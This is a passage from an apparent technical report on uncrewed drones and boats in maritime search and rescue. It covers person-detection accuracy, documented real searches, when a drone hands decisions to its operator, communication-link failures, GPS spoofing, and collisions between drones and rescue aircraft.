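These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because the tests used different thresholds and counting methods. In the last two rows, a detection counted if the person was among the detector's 16 best guesses. The sea result is probably too low, because Ning and Vandewalle trained their detectors from scratch and shrank the pictures to a third of their original width. But their "person" category includes people on boats and boards, who may be easier to see than swimmers.

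An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. In simulation, it found 37 per cent of people, compared with 22 to 30 per cent for ordinary cameras with the longer exposure. The simulation used the original, unblurred video, and waves can also trigger an event camera, so it still needs a test over real water.

The city images differed from the detector's training pictures in more than darkness, which may explain part of that failure. Training on artificially darkened pictures improved detection in simulated darkness, but raised the number found in the real night images only from two to four.

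Benchmark scores can mislead when test images also appear in the training data. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 published test images in their copy of HERIDAL were exact duplicates of training images, and they removed these before running their own tests.

False alarms also rose in new places. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of YOLO11n, a widely used small detector, to allow 0.5 false detections per image at one location. At 15 others, the detector averaged 0.87. At that rate, 10,000 images would produce 8,700 false detections, compared with 100 in the worked example. Many would be repeats of the same rock or bush, and the sea has neither, but the worked example may still assume too few false alarms. Two detectors with similar overall accuracy can also produce very different numbers of false alarms, as *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy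 Search and Rescue* (2026) found with 4,400 images that contained no people.

A second check by software can improve recall, which rose from 45 to 54 per cent when a larger model on the ground re-scored the 16 best fragments from each image. False detections fell at only six of the 15 locations, so a person would still have many to dismiss.

### What happened in real searches

The search for the missing hiker Patricia Wu-Murad is a well-documented failure. Venkat and Anjali report that the detector had found 84 per cent of people in the HERIDAL dataset, with a precision of 79 per cent. On 18,759 images from the search, it missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Murphy and Manzini (2023) report in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* that four images went to search teams, but none led to a useful clue.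 The forest canopy was dense, and an injured hiker covered in dirt and leaves would have looked very different from the people in the training images.

Software had helped to save a man in south-eastern Poland two years earlier. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a 65-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had recently had a stroke. A night search with a thermal camera had failed to find him. The next day, drones took 782 colour images on four flights, and a program called SARUAV marked 81 possible people. Analysts checked them all in about six minutes, or less than five seconds each.

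The program took less than two minutes to process the images from the flight that had photographed the missing person, but the analyst stopped checking its alerts partway through and resumed hours later. Rescuers did not learn his location until 18:21, four and a half hours after they first started the program. He survived, but the delay shows why someone has to be responsible for checking all the alerts.

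In August 2024, rescuers in South Tyrol used SARUAV to find a body in an area that two helicopters had already searched, according to the University of Wrocław. The university calls the Polish case the world's first automatic detection in a real search, but Vedomosti's *«Лиза Алерт»: ИИ впервые помог найти пропавшего человека в 2019 году* (2026) reports that the Russian volunteer group LizaAlert dates its first AI-assisted find to 2019.

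Successful searches probably attract more publicity than failures. Ivanchin reported in October 2026 that software and then human reviewers had examined more than 90,000 drone images for LizaAlert in the search for a missing family (*Свыше 90 тысяч снимков с воздуха в поисках Усольцевых проанализировал ИИ*). The report does not mention a find.

All of these searches were on land. Rescuers looking for a helmet on a mountain can wait for better weather, but a swimmer drifts and cools in the meantime. One of the best field results, from an earlier experiment that Venkat and Anjali describe, is also of limited use at sea. A drone combined thermal images from several positions to see through forest, and found 38 of 42 hidden people with only one false alert. The method needed people to stay still, and the drone, flying at about one metre per second, took eight flights to cover six hectares, while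 Zone A alone covers 800.

### When the drone should ask for help

Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, proposed that a drone should make fewer decisions by itself when its vision becomes unreliable. In their river-rescue example, the drone follows three rules:

- If the confidence score is high and the detector seems reliable in the current conditions, the drone starts tracking the possible victim and notifies the operator.
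- If the score is high but the detector seems unreliable, it asks permission to start tracking.
- If the score is only moderate, it sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its task.

Suppose a drone normally starts tracking a possible person when the detection score is above 0.4, and a shape in the river scores 0.43. If it is snowing and the training pictures included little snow, the drone instead refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more pictures.

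The score alone isn't enough because a detector can give wrong answers high scores, especially in conditions that differ from its training. For example, it might give a buoy in unfamiliar light a score of 0.95. The proposal therefore adds two checks. In one, the software runs the detector several times with different parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In the other, it compares the current weather, light and terrain with those in the training pictures.

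Neither check is foolproof. The repeated runs share the same training, so they can all make the same mistake. The comparison works only for conditions the designers included, and a list with rain and snow might leave out sea foam. If several drones request help at once, the proposal lets some decide on their own until the operator is free, which removes the human check when the operator is busiest. Abraham and colleagues had built parts of the system but had not yet tested it as a whole.

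A more basic problem is that all three rules begin with a possible sighting. At dusk, a detector may mark nothing, so the drone sends no queries and the operator can't tell an empty sea from a failed detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring light levels on board the aircraft and not relying mainly on a detector in conditions where it finds almost nobody. In the capsize, the display could warn "Too dark for reliable detection" even when there are no alerts. The mission coordinator would then know to send a thermal camera over the same water, and to use a sweep width close to zero for the first pass when revising the map.

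## Preparing for lost communication and lost position

Vehicles send sightings to shore and receive operators' commands over radio, satellite and acoustic links, which can fail during a rescue. Without a working link, sightings don't reach the mission coordinator and the operator can't control the vehicle. A vehicle can also lose track of its position, and then it may send back a clear picture of a swimmer with the wrong coordinates.

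### From the control room to the seabed

In the capsize, suppose a satellite link connects operators in a control room ashore to the lifeboat and the uncrewed surface vehicle. The lifeboat carries the radio that controls the quadcopters. The surface vehicle carries an acoustic modem, which exchanges data with the underwater vehicle as pulses of sound, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance.

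An order to repeat a sonar line goes by satellite to the surface vehicle and then through the water to the underwater vehicle, and the reply returns the same way. Each relay in such a chain extends the range but adds a possible point of failure. If the surface vehicle loses power, the operators also lose contact with the underwater vehicle, even though it still works. *Minimizing Maximum Latency of Task Offloading for Multi-UAV-assisted Maritime Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which drones and surface vehicles relay data to rescue ships and the coordination centre.

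| Link | Time for a command and reply | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Control room to surface vehicle, by satellite | Usually under a second | A provider's outage, or too many video streams at once |
| Lifeboat to quadcopter, by radio over 3 km | 20 millionths of a second, plus processing | The headland, interference or a low antenna |
| Surface vehicle to underwater vehicle, by sound over 3 km | 4 seconds, plus processing | Engine noise, bubbles or distance |
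| On-scene coordinator to mission coordinator, by voice | Seconds to minutes | A busy channel, or a crew with their hands full |

Antenna height matters at sea because the Earth's curve blocks most of the radio signals that these vehicles use. If h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly:

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Two boats with antennas 2 metres above the water can be at most about 12 km apart and stay in direct radio contact. If one antenna is on a drone at 100 metres, the limit rises to about 47 km. Waves and weak transmitters often make the real range much shorter. A quadcopter can restore a broken link by climbing and acting as a relay, but it may then have to stop searching.

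Satellite links work beyond the horizon, but a whole team may then depend on one company. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, reports that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, Starlink had also had trouble carrying the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once. The Navy's report on those tests found faults with radios and another company's network too, so replacing Starlink would not have solved every problem.

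A second link helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two Starlink terminals on one boat protect against a broken terminal but not against a network outage. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a land vehicle and a drone that use separate wireless links for different purposes. One link carries commands, reports on the drone's condition and urgent position data.

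IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* contains a new safety code for autonomous ships that takes a similar approach. Under the code, the connection should keep its capacity after any single failure, and the operating plan should rank data in advance so that the most important messages get through when capacity drops. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the code covers cargo ships and is voluntary for now, but a rescue service can still follow the same approach. For the capsize, commands to stop and alerts about possible casualties should come first, then positions and small still pictures, then live video.

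### Old positions and late commands

An acoustic command takes two seconds to reach an underwater vehicle 3 km away, and the reply takes another two. An operator can't steer around wreckage with a four-second delay, so the vehicle has to avoid it by itself. Acoustic links also carry little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a 50-kilobyte sonar image would take almost seven minutes to send.

Delays above the surface are shorter but can still be dangerous. If a boat is moving at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) and its latest position report is five seconds old, it may be 50 metres from where the screen shows it. When the screen shows a gap of 60 metres between the boat and a swimmer, the actual gap may be 10 metres, well inside the 30-metre limit in the mission definition.

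The land-and-air system sends the time and velocity with each position, so software can estimate where the vehicle is now. The estimate will be wrong if the vehicle has turned since its last report, so the display should show the report's age and a circle of possible positions that grows until the next report arrives. For a boat that can reach 10 metres per second, the circle's radius should grow by 10 metres every second.

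Commands can also be out of date. Suppose an operator approves a float drop just as the link fails, and the command gets through two minutes later. A one-knot current will have carried the swimmer about 60 metres in that time, and the quadcopter may be above empty water. Every approval should therefore have an expiry time. Commands also need serial numbers, because an operator who gets no reply to "move ten metres closer" may send it again, and the drone could move 20 metres.

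### Five days in Plymouth Sound

*An Experimental Approach to the Challenges of Mission Planning* (Turnock, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes trials held in October 2019 in Plymouth Sound, on the south coast of England. Engineers from the University of Southampton and the company Thales tried to run a surface vehicle, underwater vehicles and a drone from one planning system. The mission was a seabed survey, but it needed much the same chain of communication as a rescue.

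The surface vehicle was a 3-metre electric boat, and the underwater vehicles were less than a metre long. A small fixed-wing drone flew from a campsite. The planning system, on a crewed inflatable boat, shared the mission with teams at the wharf and in the drone's control van. The engineers installed nothing on the vehicles because changes could have undermined the manufacturers' safety checks. One of the project's aims was to reduce the number of people needed per vehicle, but the trials took a team of 16.

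The team originally planned for the surface vehicle to relay messages to an underwater vehicle by sound, which was the most difficult link. The available vehicles couldn't do this, so before the trials began, the team planned instead for the underwater vehicle to connect directly to the support boat when it surfaced.

On the second day, the surface vehicle worked reliably only within about 20 metres of the support boat. The team could not balance the underwater vehicles to float steeply enough to lift their antennas clear of the water, and decided not to launch them in case they were lost. The drone flew under manual control but landed heavily, and the team replaced it with a lighter one.

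On the third day, the surface vehicle's range improved to about 200 metres, still too short for the trial, and everyone returned to the wharf early. The manufacturer's support team helped find and fix the communication fault that afternoon. On the fourth day, the planning system sent a joint mission to all the vehicles, but hardware problems stopped all except the drone from carrying it out.

Turnock and colleagues conclude that their system was able to "plan and execute" missions with several vehicles. The logs support the claim about planning, but a mission carried out by only one vehicle is not evidence of vehicles working together. The ranges of 20 and 200 metres resulted from a fault, so they don't show what is typical for uncrewed boats. The planning system was also an early version, built in four months.

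Turnock and colleagues found that the manufacturers' closed systems made connections harder to understand, and that inconsistent settings were difficult to detect. They also thought that testing the whole system in the laboratory earlier might have exposed some of the software faults. A rescue service should test each link at its full working distance, because a boat that responds well beside the pier may be out of contact a few hundred metres away. It should also check that each vehicle can carry out the plans it receives.

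### What a vehicle does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle is programmed to do when its connection to the operator fails. Each of the usual options has some merit, but any of them could be dangerous in the capsize.

| Behaviour | When it helps | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | A quadcopter marks a casualty until the lifeboat arrives | It blocks the rescue helicopter, or its battery dies above the casualty |
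| Continue the task | The fixed-wing drone finishes its search lines and brings back the pictures | The on-scene coordinator has cleared the airspace for a helicopter, but the drone keeps flying |
| Return | A vehicle brings its recordings home | A quadcopter leaves the only casualty anyone has found |
| Surface | The underwater vehicle regains radio contact and satellite positioning | It comes up under the hull or near the lifeboat's propellers |
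| Land | A drone with a failing battery comes down under control | It lands in the sea, perhaps on a swimmer, and its pictures sink |

The words "hold" and "return" can also mislead. A boat set to "hold" may stop its engine and drift with the current, or it may use the engine to stay in place, which keeps the propeller turning. A quadcopter set to "return" may fly to where it took off. If it took off from the lifeboat, which has since travelled at 10 knots for ten minutes, the quadcopter will arrive 3 km from the deck.

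One fixed lost-communication setting for each vehicle is therefore not enough. A quadcopter that loses communication before it has found anyone can usually go home. If it is watching a casualty, it should probably stay until its battery reaches the reserve, keeping a little to one side so that it doesn't fall on them. It could then fly to an agreed landing place ashore. Starting the watching task should change the setting automatically, because an operator who has just found someone may forget to do it.

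A vehicle that loses its connection can first try to restore it. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) describes four behaviours that researchers proposed in 2004: moving to the nearest open space, to a stored waypoint, to a nearby slope, or to the last known position of the nearest teammate. At sea, a drone could climb or return to where the link last worked. Moving to a teammate's last known position is riskier if that teammate is a lifeboat with people in the water beside it.

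Another approach is to give each robot a fallback along with its plan. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), a central computer tells each robot whether to commit to a new route. If no message arrives in time, the robot follows the last route it committed to, sometimes after hovering. The robot always has instructions to follow, but an old route can't account for a helicopter that arrived after it was planned.

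### Telling the people nearby

Operators can't give a vehicle new instructions while its link is down, so they have to choose its lost-link behaviour before launch and review that choice whenever the mission changes. A new search area, a helicopter's arrival or a confirmed find could each make the old choice unsafe.

Nearby crews need to know the instructions too. If a quadcopter stops above a swimmer, the lifeboat's skipper can't tell by looking whether an operator is holding it there or it has lost contact and will leave in two minutes. A short written card for each vehicle could state how long it waits, which way it goes, at what height, and how someone on the spot can stop it. The operator should also announce a lost link by radio, so the helicopter's pilot and the lifeboat's crew know which instructions now apply.

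Under the IMO's code, ships would enter a predefined fallback state when necessary after losing their connection. Remote operators should always know the state of the link and which location has control, and no two locations should have control at once. The last rule matters most when the connection returns. For example, the lifeboat's crew might take over the surface vehicle with a handheld controller while the shore link is down. If control automatically returned to the shore, an operator with outdated information could start the propeller while the crew were lifting someone out of the water. The lifeboat should keep control until its crew explicitly hand it back.

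### Searches that nobody can verify

When a vehicle is lost, its search results may be lost too. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models an underwater search in which some vehicles never return. The area covered by a lost vehicle counts as unsearched unless that vehicle had already shared its results with another. Neighbouring vehicles exchange results when their search patterns bring them closest together, which considerably increases the total area covered. The model treats this exchange as instantaneous, but sending data over an acoustic link takes time.

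The same rule should apply to the probability map for the capsize. If the drone crashed at the end of its two-hour flight, before anyone received its pictures or detection results, the probability for zone A should stay at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.33. The drone should therefore send short reports throughout the flight, giving the area covered, the state of the camera and any detections, even when the link is too slow for video.

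### Missing and false positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means sending false data that makes a vehicle or its operator accept the wrong position. The false data can be either imitation satellite signals or messages inserted into the vehicle's own network.

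A false position can leave every display looking normal, without the alarm that a missing position normally sets off. In the capsize, an error of 500 metres could send the lifeboat to the wrong place after a find. It would also shift the search record, so the coordinator might count water as searched that no drone had flown over.

Some false positions are easy to catch. If a boat's satellite receiver shows that it has moved 300 metres in ten seconds, but its speed log shows 5 metres per second, one of them must be wrong. A slow change is harder to notice, because false signals that move the reported position by half a metre per second look just like a one-knot current. To tell the difference, the vehicle needs a separate measurement, such as its radar distance from a charted headland.

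### Finding a position without satellites

A vehicle can start from its last good position and keep track of its own movement. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the changes. Small errors grow quickly. With a constant error b in the measured acceleration, the position error after time t is:

error = ½bt²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate is 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. Measuring speed directly slows this growth, but a log that measures speed through the water does not detect the current. A one-knot current alone causes an error of about 300 metres in ten minutes.

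Underwater vehicles lose satellite positioning on every dive. Turnock and colleagues describe underwater gliders that estimate their position from their own motion and depth, then correct it by satellite when they surface. *Drone Carrier* (Dong, Ud Din and colleagues, 2025) describes an uncrewed boat fitted with a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed over the ground. This measurement accounts for drift caused by the current, but the boat's position estimate still needs an occasional fix from an outside source.

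Software can locate a boat by matching a radar picture of the coast to a chart or satellite image, but Dong and colleagues consider radar expensive and power-hungry for small boats. Laser scanners and cameras need distinct features nearby, which may be absent on the open sea.

Researchers at WARA-PS, the Swedish arena, had tested another form of chart matching by 2021. Their software began with thousands of possible positions around the boat's starting point and moved them according to the boat's speed and heading. It then compared the depth measured under the boat with the charted depth at each possible position. The software gave more weight to positions that matched well, drew a new set from them and repeated the process. Over a flat seabed, many positions match equally well, so the researchers added measurements of the Earth's magnetic field.

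In a simulation that also used accurate inertial sensors, the average error was 10.2 metres. The team then recorded data on a 16-metre naval patrol craft, using its ordinary compass and speed log, and added bearings to visible landmarks. Satellite positions served as the reference. When run on these recordings, the software was more accurate and robust when it combined several sources than when it used depth or magnetism alone. Because the test was offline, it did not show that an uncrewed boat could steer by the result.

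In later work with recordings from the arena, people supplied the bearings by pointing to the same landmark in a 360-degree picture and a virtual model of the coast, and low-quality pictures were enough. This is a useful job for an operator when software can't recognise a lighthouse through rain. However, a 2-degree error in the bearing of a landmark 2 km away shifts the position estimate by about 70 metres, and the method needs a working link to the operator.

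### Getting a position from another vehicle

A nearby vehicle can supply a position as well. The boat built by Dong and colleagues has six short-range radio units above its deck that guide its drones as they land. The boat gets its initial directions from a camera on the shore. The design assumes waves no higher than 1.5 metres and visibility of more than 2 km, so fog could remove the visual guidance during a search.

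Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, tested a system that lets one drone guide another. The system combines checks on a drone's position, battery, motors and communications to decide whether the drone should continue, hold, return or land. If one of three drones can't finish, the system can divide that drone's work between the other two. Runtime monitors, software that checks stated conditions during a mission, do much of this.

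In the spoofing test, the researchers pulled one drone off its mapping route by sending falsified messages within the drones' control software. The system detected the attack, and a second drone used its camera to locate the first and guide it to a safe landing without GPS. The researchers did not transmit false satellite signals. The attack detector inspects network traffic, so the system would have to detect false signals arriving through the antenna with its separate checks on GPS quality. Such signals could also affect both drones at once, leaving neither with a reliable position to share.

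The system's reported 91 per cent availability, compared with 80 per cent without it, should also be read with care because it comes from a single scenario, in which a drone's battery overheated and its charge suddenly fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Without the system, the drone went back for a new battery, whereas with it the drone carried on until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, by which time it had finished. Few rescue services would accept a 0.9 probability of failure for a drone flying above swimmers.

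The 99.8 per cent figure is the accuracy of the person-detection software after the drone had descended for a better view, not the share of missing people the system found. Accuracy can also be misleading when most frames are empty. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, 20 of which showed a person, a detector that never marked anyone would also be 99.8 per cent accurate.

In *AUSLUN*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a drone to guide a boat that has no satellite positioning. The drone hovers 7.5 metres up beside the shore, where it can track its own position by combining camera images of the coast with inertial measurements. It searches the water with a zoom camera and measures the distance to a target vessel with a laser. It gets the distance to the boat it is guiding through the data link, in steps of 10 metres. The drone calculates both vessels' positions from these distances and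 the camera's direction, then sends the boat a course.

In a field test off Yas Island in Abu Dhabi, the estimated distance between the boat and the target fell from 1,388 to 214 metres. When the team interrupted the drone's view of the boat, the drone widened its view, scanned in a growing spiral around the last known direction, found the boat and resumed guiding it. In a separate test against GPS, the average error in the boat's position was 11.4 metres, and 95 per cent of errors were no more than 16.0 metres. Calculating each position without combining measurements over time gave an average error of 27.5 metres.

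An error of 11 metres would still bring a boat close to a capsized hull, but it is more than a third of a 30-metre safety distance around a swimmer. The boat would need its own sensors for the final approach, as it did in the test. Yang and colleagues tested the full mission and the recovery only once each, with a stationary vessel in clear view of the shore. A drifting swimmer is a much smaller target, and a swimmer beyond the headland would be out of sight.

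AUSLUN also replaces satellite positioning with a radio link, and interference could block both. In the capsize, the surface vehicle would then have no outside source of position and no contact with its operator. "Return to the lifeboat" would be a poor instruction because the vehicle couldn't locate itself or the lifeboat. It therefore needs a second lost-link behaviour for when its position is unreliable, such as slowing down, using its own sensors to keep clear of people and rocks, and showing a light that the lifeboat's crew will recognise.

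## Keeping crews, aircraft and casualties safe around uncrewed vehicles

Even with a working link and an accurate position, an uncrewed vehicle can hit the people it is there to help. On 7 July 2025, a drone collided with a Black Hawk helicopter near Ingram, Texas, during the response to floods on the Guadalupe River. County officials blamed a privately operated drone and called the collision "entirely preventable". KPRC's *‘Entirely preventable’* (2025) carries a correction that the City of Kerrville made three weeks later, after testimony to state lawmakers indicated that the drone was an authorised search and rescue drone that had flown too high and stalled.

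The distinction matters because a team can give orders to its own drones but not to a stranger's. The two problems need different remedies.

### How two authorised aircraft collided

The Texas state police flew their drones in teams of two pilots, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's account, reposted as *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025, near Ingram* (2025). One pilot flew the drone while the other listened to several radio frequencies and watched the sky. If they heard another aircraft nearby, they lowered the drone to 50 feet (15 metres) and waited.

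Drones were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet (61 metres), and crewed aircraft at or above 400 feet (122 metres) unless they had a specific need to go lower. The drone pilot had learned of these limits by word of mouth. Before the collision, the drone team was flying the drone manually to the start of a programmed grid. Its two pilots neither saw nor heard other traffic, then lost communication with the drone and watched the helicopter make an emergency landing. Nobody was hurt, but the collision destroyed the drone and substantially damaged the helicopter's tail rotor.

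*Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter* differs from the safety board's account in reporting that the drone was returning home automatically from a mapping flight and that the helicopter was undamaged. The board's account is more reliable on the damage because it is based on an inspection of the tail rotor blades. The automatic return is still worth checking, because many drones climb to a preset height before they fly home, and a setting above 200 feet would have taken this drone out of its layer.

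The board's account doesn't give the height of the collision, so it is unclear whether the drone climbed too high or the helicopter descended. Either way, the 200-foot gap protected only aircraft that stayed in their own layers, and the rule allowed helicopters to leave theirs. When a helicopter did, the drone team depended on hearing its radio call, and they couldn't tell from a silent radio whether the sky was empty or they had missed a call.

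### Drones from outside the team

In January 2025, a man launched a small drone from the roof of a car park, flew it more than 1.5 miles (2.4 km) towards the Los Angeles wildfires and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) reports that the collision left a six-inch (15-centimetre) hole in the plane's wing, and that the man was sentenced to prison and home confinement and ordered to pay more than $150,000 in fines and restitution. Winton and Fry of the Los Angeles Times reported that the plane was out of service for about five days.

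A drone also hit a Los Angeles police helicopter during a brush fire in July 2026. Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026) reports that the helicopter had to land at Van Nuys Airport with minor damage. Responders had one fewer aircraft until the helicopter could fly again, no matter who was flying the drone.

Flight restrictions, prosecutions and public appeals are aimed at outsiders. The restriction over the flooded area in Texas banned private and unauthorised aircraft, but did nothing to keep two authorised ones apart. A restriction also doesn't remove a drone already in the air. If someone in the capsize team sights an unknown drone, the team should first quickly account for its own drones. Crewed aircraft should keep away until the team has identified the drone or watched it leave.

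### Sharing the air and the water

Rescue services have little international guidance on this. According to the International Maritime Rescue Federation's *Your Feedback Needed on Use of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in SAR Operations*, the IAMSAR Manual mentions the subject only briefly, and the United States has submitted a paper on how the manual could cover remotely piloted aircraft and other autonomous craft. The US National Search and Rescue Committee has a drone addendum to accompany the American supplement to the manual. A service still has to turn general guidance into zones and radio calls for its own vehicles.

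One way to keep aircraft safe around drones is to write "plays" for them, like those of a sports team. *Uncrewed Aerial System Integration in United States Coast Guard Search and Rescue* (2026), a conference paper from Penn State, developed plays for helicopters and drones working together in different phases of a search. It derived the safety constraints from STPA, a method of hazard analysis, and simulated the plays in a range of conditions to see how well the aircraft searched and coordinated. Adding drones could make the search more effective without increasing the risk, as long as the aircraft were properly coordinated.

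That proviso is difficult to meet. The Texas responders also had a coordination plan, with separate heights and a drill for avoiding traffic, but it failed. A rescue service should test any play with a missed radio call, a helicopter below its agreed height and a drone that has lost its link before relying on it.

A play for the capsized boat could start from these zones. The heights are close to those in Texas, and the other distances are invented.

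| Zone | Normal user | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Air over the hull, up to 60 m | Quadcopters | They leave before the helicopter comes in |
| Air over the hull, 60 to 120 m | Nobody | Aircraft cross only with permission |
| Air over the hull, above 120 m | Rescue helicopter | The pilot asks before descending |
| Air beyond the headland | Fixed-wing drone | It stays there while the helicopter is near the hull |
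| Water within 200 m of the hull | Lifeboat | The surface vehicle enters only if the skipper asks for it |
| Water beneath that circle | Underwater vehicle | It does not surface inside the circle |

Everyone has to measure height from the same level. Many small drones show their height above the take-off point. If a quadcopter took off from a 40-metre cliff, its display would read 60 metres when it was 100 metres above the sea, well into the empty layer.

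The zones also need one person who can declare them clear. In the capsize, this authority belongs with the on-scene coordinator, but that is the lifeboat's skipper, who may be lifting someone out of the water when the helicopter calls. The skipper could hand the job to a named air coordinator, and everybody should hear the handover on the radio. The helicopter's arrival might then go like this:

1. Ten minutes away, the pilot announces the helicopter's position, height and expected arrival time.
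2. The air coordinator chooses who will watch the casualty once the quadcopter has gone. This could be someone on the lifeboat, or the surface vehicle's operator using its camera.
3. The operators land the quadcopters, stop the surface vehicle outside the circle and keep the underwater vehicle down. Each reports when this is done, not when it is about to be.
4. The air coordinator checks the reports against the vehicles' positions and tells the pilot that the zone is clear. If one vehicle hasn't reported, the zone is not clear.
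5. After the helicopter leaves, the vehicles wait until the air coordinator reopens the zone.

The second step is easy to forget. Clearing drones from the airspace removes the best view of the casualty, and rotor wash can blow a light float away from the person holding it.

An order for drones to clear the zone has to go out well before anyone on the scene can hear the helicopter coming. A quadcopter might need 20 seconds to descend from 60 metres and 100 seconds to fly a kilometre to its landing place, and a helicopter at 120 knots covers about 7.4 km in those two minutes. If a quadcopter has lost its link, the air coordinator can use its lost-link instructions to predict when it will leave, but the helicopter pilot should wait until somebody has seen it go.

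### Boats that start or stop unexpectedly

Agreed zones at sea and the collision rules that vessels already have to follow don't help much if a boat moves when everyone thinks it is stopped. In June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat during a US Navy test when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain was thrown into the water. Someone had mistakenly sent a command that started the uncrewed boat's engine. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that the captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

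A few weeks later, in another test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, another ran into it at high speed. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave and rising out of the water just before the impact. The stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair, the model that later carried out the rescue off Oman.

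A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and the outside software that controlled them. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, so this explanation comes from one anonymous source. According to Dawn, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers.

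These were tests of military boats, and a rescue service would probably run its boats more slowly near people, but an engine that starts without warning is dangerous at any speed. If the lifeboat's crew have to tow the surface vehicle or lean over its side, they need a switch on the vehicle that cuts its engine and that no remote command can reverse. The July collision also suggests that when one vehicle stops unexpectedly, others nearby should slow down or hold until someone knows why.

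### The last 30 metres

To obey the 30-metre propeller rule, the surface vehicle could stop its propeller at that distance from a swimmer and let the wind carry it the rest of the way. At a drift speed of 0.3 metres per second, it would take 100 seconds to arrive. If it drifted 10 degrees off course, it would pass about 5 metres to one side of the swimmer, which may be further than an exhausted person can swim.

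The hull can also injure someone with the propeller stopped. A moving boat's energy depends on its mass m and speed v:

E = ½mv²

At 1 metre per second, a one-tonne boat has 500 joules of kinetic energy and a 40-kilogram boat has 20. In open water, much of this energy would go into pushing the swimmer aside, but waves also move the hull up and down. When a 7-metre boat pitches by 8 degrees, its bow rises or falls by about half a metre, and a swimmer reaching for it could be underneath.

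A person who gets to the boat safely still has to climb aboard. Cold hands lose their grip, wet clothing is heavy, and a deck half a metre above the water can be out of reach for someone who is tired or hurt. Ropes along the waterline and a low step help people who can use their arms. An unconscious person can't use the ropes or step, or hold on to a float.

The operator therefore needs to judge whether a casualty can hold on before choosing what to send. One way is to ask the person through a loudspeaker to raise an arm. If the person does not respond, the surface vehicle should keep its distance and mark the position, and the lifeboat should usually go to that casualty first. A raised arm is only weak evidence that someone can climb, so the operator should keep watching for signs of exhaustion.

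A group is harder to help than one swimmer because everyone may swim to the first boat at once. An uncrewed boat has nobody on deck to tell people to wait or push off from the hull, or to pull in the person who is struggling most.

### A large boat carrying a small one

More than a decade ago, a European project called ICARUS tried to solve this problem with two uncrewed boats. A large, fast boat would carry a small, slow one to the disaster area and release it to approach the survivors. Matos, Silva and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unmanned Maritime Systems for Search and Rescue* that most uncrewed boats of the time were designed for monitoring, surveillance or defence, where designers had less reason to think about people in the water.

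One of the large boats, the U-Ranger, weighed more than a tonne and could exceed 40 knots. It had cameras for spotting survivors, and radar and laser scanners for avoiding obstacles. The radar had trouble during sharp turns and was reliable only for obstacles more than 50 to 100 metres away, so it was least useful at close range, where a swimmer would be in most danger from the hull.

The small boat, which the engineers called an unmanned capsule, was 1.5 metres long and weighed up to 40 kilograms. Its folded life raft and gas bottle added 8 kilograms. At the same speed, the capsule had less than a twenty-fifth of the U-Ranger's kinetic energy. It used a water jet, which has no exposed propeller to injure survivors, although the jet's intake can still catch loose clothing or rope.

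The larger boat carried the capsule on a ramp, held by an electric latch that an operator released remotely. The capsule could then follow preset waypoints, or the operator could steer it from a console that showed its position and battery level. In "anchor" mode it used its motor to stay in place, and in "idle" mode it drifted. If the operator chose idle mode by mistake, the raft could blow away from the person it had been sent to help.

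When the capsule reached the survivors, the raft inflated automatically. The survivors had to get into it by themselves, according to *Search and Rescue Robotics*, the book that describes the project. The two-boat design made the approach safer, but a person who couldn't climb in still needed a crew's help.

Martins (2016), in *Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles in Air, Land and Sea*, lists sea trials from 2012 on, including tests of the capsule and its release system in 2013 and 2014. The final demonstration took place at the Alfeite naval base near Lisbon on 9 and 10 July 2015. Hydro International's *ICARUS Robotic Search and Rescue Ready from 2016* reports that 24 partners from nine countries took part and that the boats and drones were connected in a shared network.

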